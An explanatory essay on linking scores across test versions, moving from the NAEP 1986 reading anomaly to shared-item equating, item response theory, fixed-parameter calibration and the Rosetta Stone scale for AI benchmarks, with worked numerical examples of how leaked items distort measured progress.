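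Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher on the panel, argued that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as less phonics in the early grades. The chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast.

NAEP's staff settled most of the question with an experiment. In 1988 they gave pupils both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test. Any gap between the versions that year had to come from the test and its procedures, because the pupils belonged to the same year. Invented numbers show how this helps:

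- In 1984, pupils average 290 on the 1984 version.
- In 1986, pupils average 278 on the 1986 version, an apparent fall of 12 points.
- In 1988, pupils average 290 on the 1984 version and 281 on the 1986 version.

The 1986 version lowers scores by 9 points, so only 3 points of the 12-point drop reflect a real decline. This assumes that the changes had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988.

The real results had the same pattern. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that investigators concluded reading had declined slightly by 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The main cause of the anomaly was probably that the 1986 test put old questions in a new context. The investigators advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Chall may have been right that there was some decline, but the quick recovery makes a lasting effect of teaching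 unlikely. The investigators still did not fully understand the results, and NAEP continued to leave the 1986 scores out of its trend reports.

NAEP then split into two programmes. The main assessment can change with the curriculum, while the long-term trend assessment keeps the same booklets and procedures. But events outside a test can still change how hard its questions are. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a science question about acid rain that became easier between 1978 and 1988, presumably because of news coverage rather than because pupils knew more science.

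Kolen also considers running the old and new versions side by side for several rounds. This costs more than a single linking study and produces two sets of scores, but the trend can continue even if the link in one round is poor. An AI evaluator could do the same by running each new model on both versions for a year.

### Dividing a difference with twenty shared items

Evaluators can use shared items to estimate how much of a score increase comes from better models and how much from an easier test, even if no model took both versions. Suppose a group of old models took version 1 and a group of new models took version 2. Each version has 100 items, 20 of which appear in both.

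| | Old models, version 1 | New models, version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 items | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| The 20 shared items | 60% | 75% | +15 |

On identical items, the new models are 15 points better. If the shared items are typical of the whole test, the new models should also have been 15 points ahead overall. They were only 6 points ahead, so version 2 must be 9 points harder:

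+6 (raw difference) = +15 (ability) − 9 (difficulty)

An old model with 60% on version 1 would therefore get about 51% on version 2.

Now suppose one shared item had leaked. The old models got it right 28% of the time, and the new models, which saw the answer in training, got it right every time. Without the leak they would have managed 40%. The leak adds only 0.6 points to their score on the whole test, but it adds 3 points to their score on the shared items, because one item is a twentieth of that set. The correct calculation is

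+5.4 = +12 − 6.6

One leaked item inflated the models' measured progress by a quarter. It also makes version 2 look harder than it is, so an evaluator who converted old scores to the new version would make them 2.4 points too low.

Comparing the shared items one by one would reveal this leak. The new models gained 72 points on the leaked item and an average of 12 on the other 19. The evaluator should investigate an item that stands out like this before removing it, since the new models might really have learned the skill it tests. If all 20 items had leaked, none would stand out, and all the gains from the leak would look like progress.

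Even with the leaked item removed, the link is imprecise. If the gains on the other 19 items have a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% interval for the average gain is 12 ± 6 points, so version 2 could be anywhere from barely harder to 13 points harder. With 80 shared items, the interval would be about ±3 points.

The position of the shared items also matters. Buros, a testing centre, reviewed an odd change in Florida third-graders' 2006 results and concluded that the most likely cause was a change in the placement of the shared items. For a model, the equivalent would be moving the shared items to the end of a long prompt or changing the worked examples before them.

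### Item response theory

Subtracting percentages works well only near the middle of a scale. A model with 50% can gain 15 points, but a model with 95% cannot, however much it improves. *Item response theory* avoids this problem by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item on one scale. A common version of its formula, which *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) applies to language models, is

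chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. With a = 1, a model that improves from b to one unit above it raises its chance of success from 50% to 73%. Improving from three units above b to four raises the chance only from 95% to 98%.

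Multiple-choice tests need a minimum probability of success to account for guessing. If guessing succeeds with probability c, the chance of a correct answer becomes c plus (1 − c) times the formula above. With four options, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time.

The formula does not fix the zero of the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. If an evaluator analyses two versions separately, their scales therefore end up with different zeros. The evaluator can align them using the items that appear in both versions. If the average difficulty of these items is 0.4 in the first analysis and −0.2 in the second, and the units are the same, the evaluator adds 0.6 to every ability and difficulty in the second.

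*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) uses this approach for tests whose items change over time. It notes that the shared items need to stay stable only as a group. If one becomes harder and another becomes easier by the same amount, the link is still valid. Leaks do not cancel out, because they all make items easier.

### Adding datasets while holding old items fixed

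Many AI leaderboards grow by adding whole datasets. One way to keep the scores on one scale is to estimate every ability and difficulty again after each addition, but this becomes more expensive as the collection grows, and it changes scores that people have already quoted. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, use a method from educational testing called fixed-parameter calibration:

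1. Fit an item response model to the first dataset, using the answers of a pool of reference models.
2. Group similar items, and keep one representative item from each group as an anchor.
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate its items' difficulty and discrimination while holding those of the old anchors fixed. Then choose anchors from the new dataset.
4. Give each new model only the anchors, and predict its score on all the items.

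Old models keep their scores and don't have to run again, but the method needs a large pool of models that have answered both old and new items. On one of the two collections in the study, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable with about 100.

That collection came from the Open LLM Leaderboard and had six datasets and 395 models. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were typically within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores. The predicted ranking correlated at 0.94 with the full ranking, the same as when the researchers re-estimated everything. The second collection had 428 models, with each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate dataset, and the correlation there was 0.98.

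Averaging the scores on 100 random questions per dataset did almost as well, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.98. The 0.98 is unsurprising because 100 questions per subject is about 40% of MMLU and includes every question in some subjects. The method helps more with small samples. With 25 questions per dataset on the first collection, its correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for random questions.

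These results support using the method to save money on similar datasets. They are weaker evidence that the method can link tests across several years of progress, because Habba and colleagues added existing datasets in random order, whereas new benchmarks are usually much harder than the ones they replace. An error of 2 to 3 points is also larger than many gaps between leading models.

### The Rosetta Stone scale

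Most published results don't include answers to individual questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore apply a similar formula to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

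WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, fixes the scale with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93% for them, a gap of only 10 points. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it would predict 23% and 88%. The common scale can therefore show a large improvement that barely changes scores on an easy test.

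The formula fits benchmarks with plenty of data fairly well. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the fit averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures are for the same scores used to fit the formula, so predictions for new scores would probably be worse.

A single number also misses models' particular strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Averaging over such differences is reasonable for tracking general progress but not for choosing a model to write code.

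Several other limits come from the data:

- Many scores come from outside sources that used different prompts and agent software.
- Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so their estimated difficulty is uncertain and probably too high.
- Splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence, although the questions would be the same.
- Defective items put a ceiling on some benchmarks, but the basic formula assumes that scores can reach 100%.

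The last problem makes strong models look weaker than they are. If a benchmark's attainable maximum is 84% and its slope is 2, the formula converts a faultless model's 84% into a capability only 0.83 above the benchmark's difficulty. Entering each benchmark's attainable maximum in the formula would fix this, but would require auditing every benchmark.

The scale is more useful for long trends than for small differences or sudden changes. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI now uses the same approach to build its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

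### When a link fails

Scores from two versions of a test can be linked only if both versions measure the same thing. If version 1 requires models to explain a bug and version 2 requires them to fix it with tools, a model may be good at one and poor at the other. Evaluators can check for this by calculating the link separately for different groups of models, such as those from two developers. If a score of 60 on version 1 corresponds to 50 on version 2 for one developer's models and 56 for the other's, a single conversion will mislead readers about both.

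In Kolen's example from NAEP's two science tests in 1996, the gap between boys and girls was larger on the long-term trend test than on the main one, perhaps because the trend test had more multiple-choice questions. A single score conversion for all pupils would have hidden that difference.

A link also fails if the shared items have changed in difficulty for the new models, as the acid-rain question did for pupils. Leaks are the most obvious cause, but developers may also have trained new models on similar tasks. The models then improve more on the shared items than on the rest of the test, and the link overstates their general progress. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the shared items private and replacing a few in each version, so that no item stays in use for long.

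A link also fails when models score at the ceiling or floor on the shared items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses models outside the reference group's range by generating new items near the limit of the model's ability and attaching them to the existing scale. It is safer to add these items before the best models reach the top of the scale, because the link needs models that get some of both the old and the new items wrong.

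### What a point on the scale means

A successful link shows that two scores represent the same ability, but not how good that ability is. In item response theory, the zero point of the scale is often the average of the group that took the test. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports that changing the other test-takers in the group moved one test-taker's estimate by 69% of the spread of scores, although the items were the same.

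Fixing the zero at WinoGrande's difficulty stops it from moving, but the zero still has little meaning. A model with a capability of 0 would score 50% on WinoGrande, the same as guessing on its two-option questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability of 3 means. They suggest, among other options, measuring capability in multiples of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is 1.05 units, but this describes models only in terms of other models.

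Their other suggestion is to convert capability into METR's time horizons, which come from the time people need for tasks:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this conversion gives a time horizon of 181 minutes, between METR's original estimate of 138 and its revised one of 214. The conversion fits well overall (0.85 on the same measure as before), but a small error of 0.1 in capability changes the time horizon by about 45%. The result also has the same weakness as METR's scale, which leaves out people who failed.

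A more direct way to relate the scale to human performance is to have people answer items from it. A link that evaluators estimate from models may not apply to people, because people and models can find different items hard. In the example with twenty shared items, version 2 was 6.6 points harder for models once the leak was corrected. If careful professionals had scored 70% on version 1, the link would put them at about 63% on version 2, but they might find the new items no harder and score 70% again. The evaluator would have to give version 2 to a similar group of professionals to find out.
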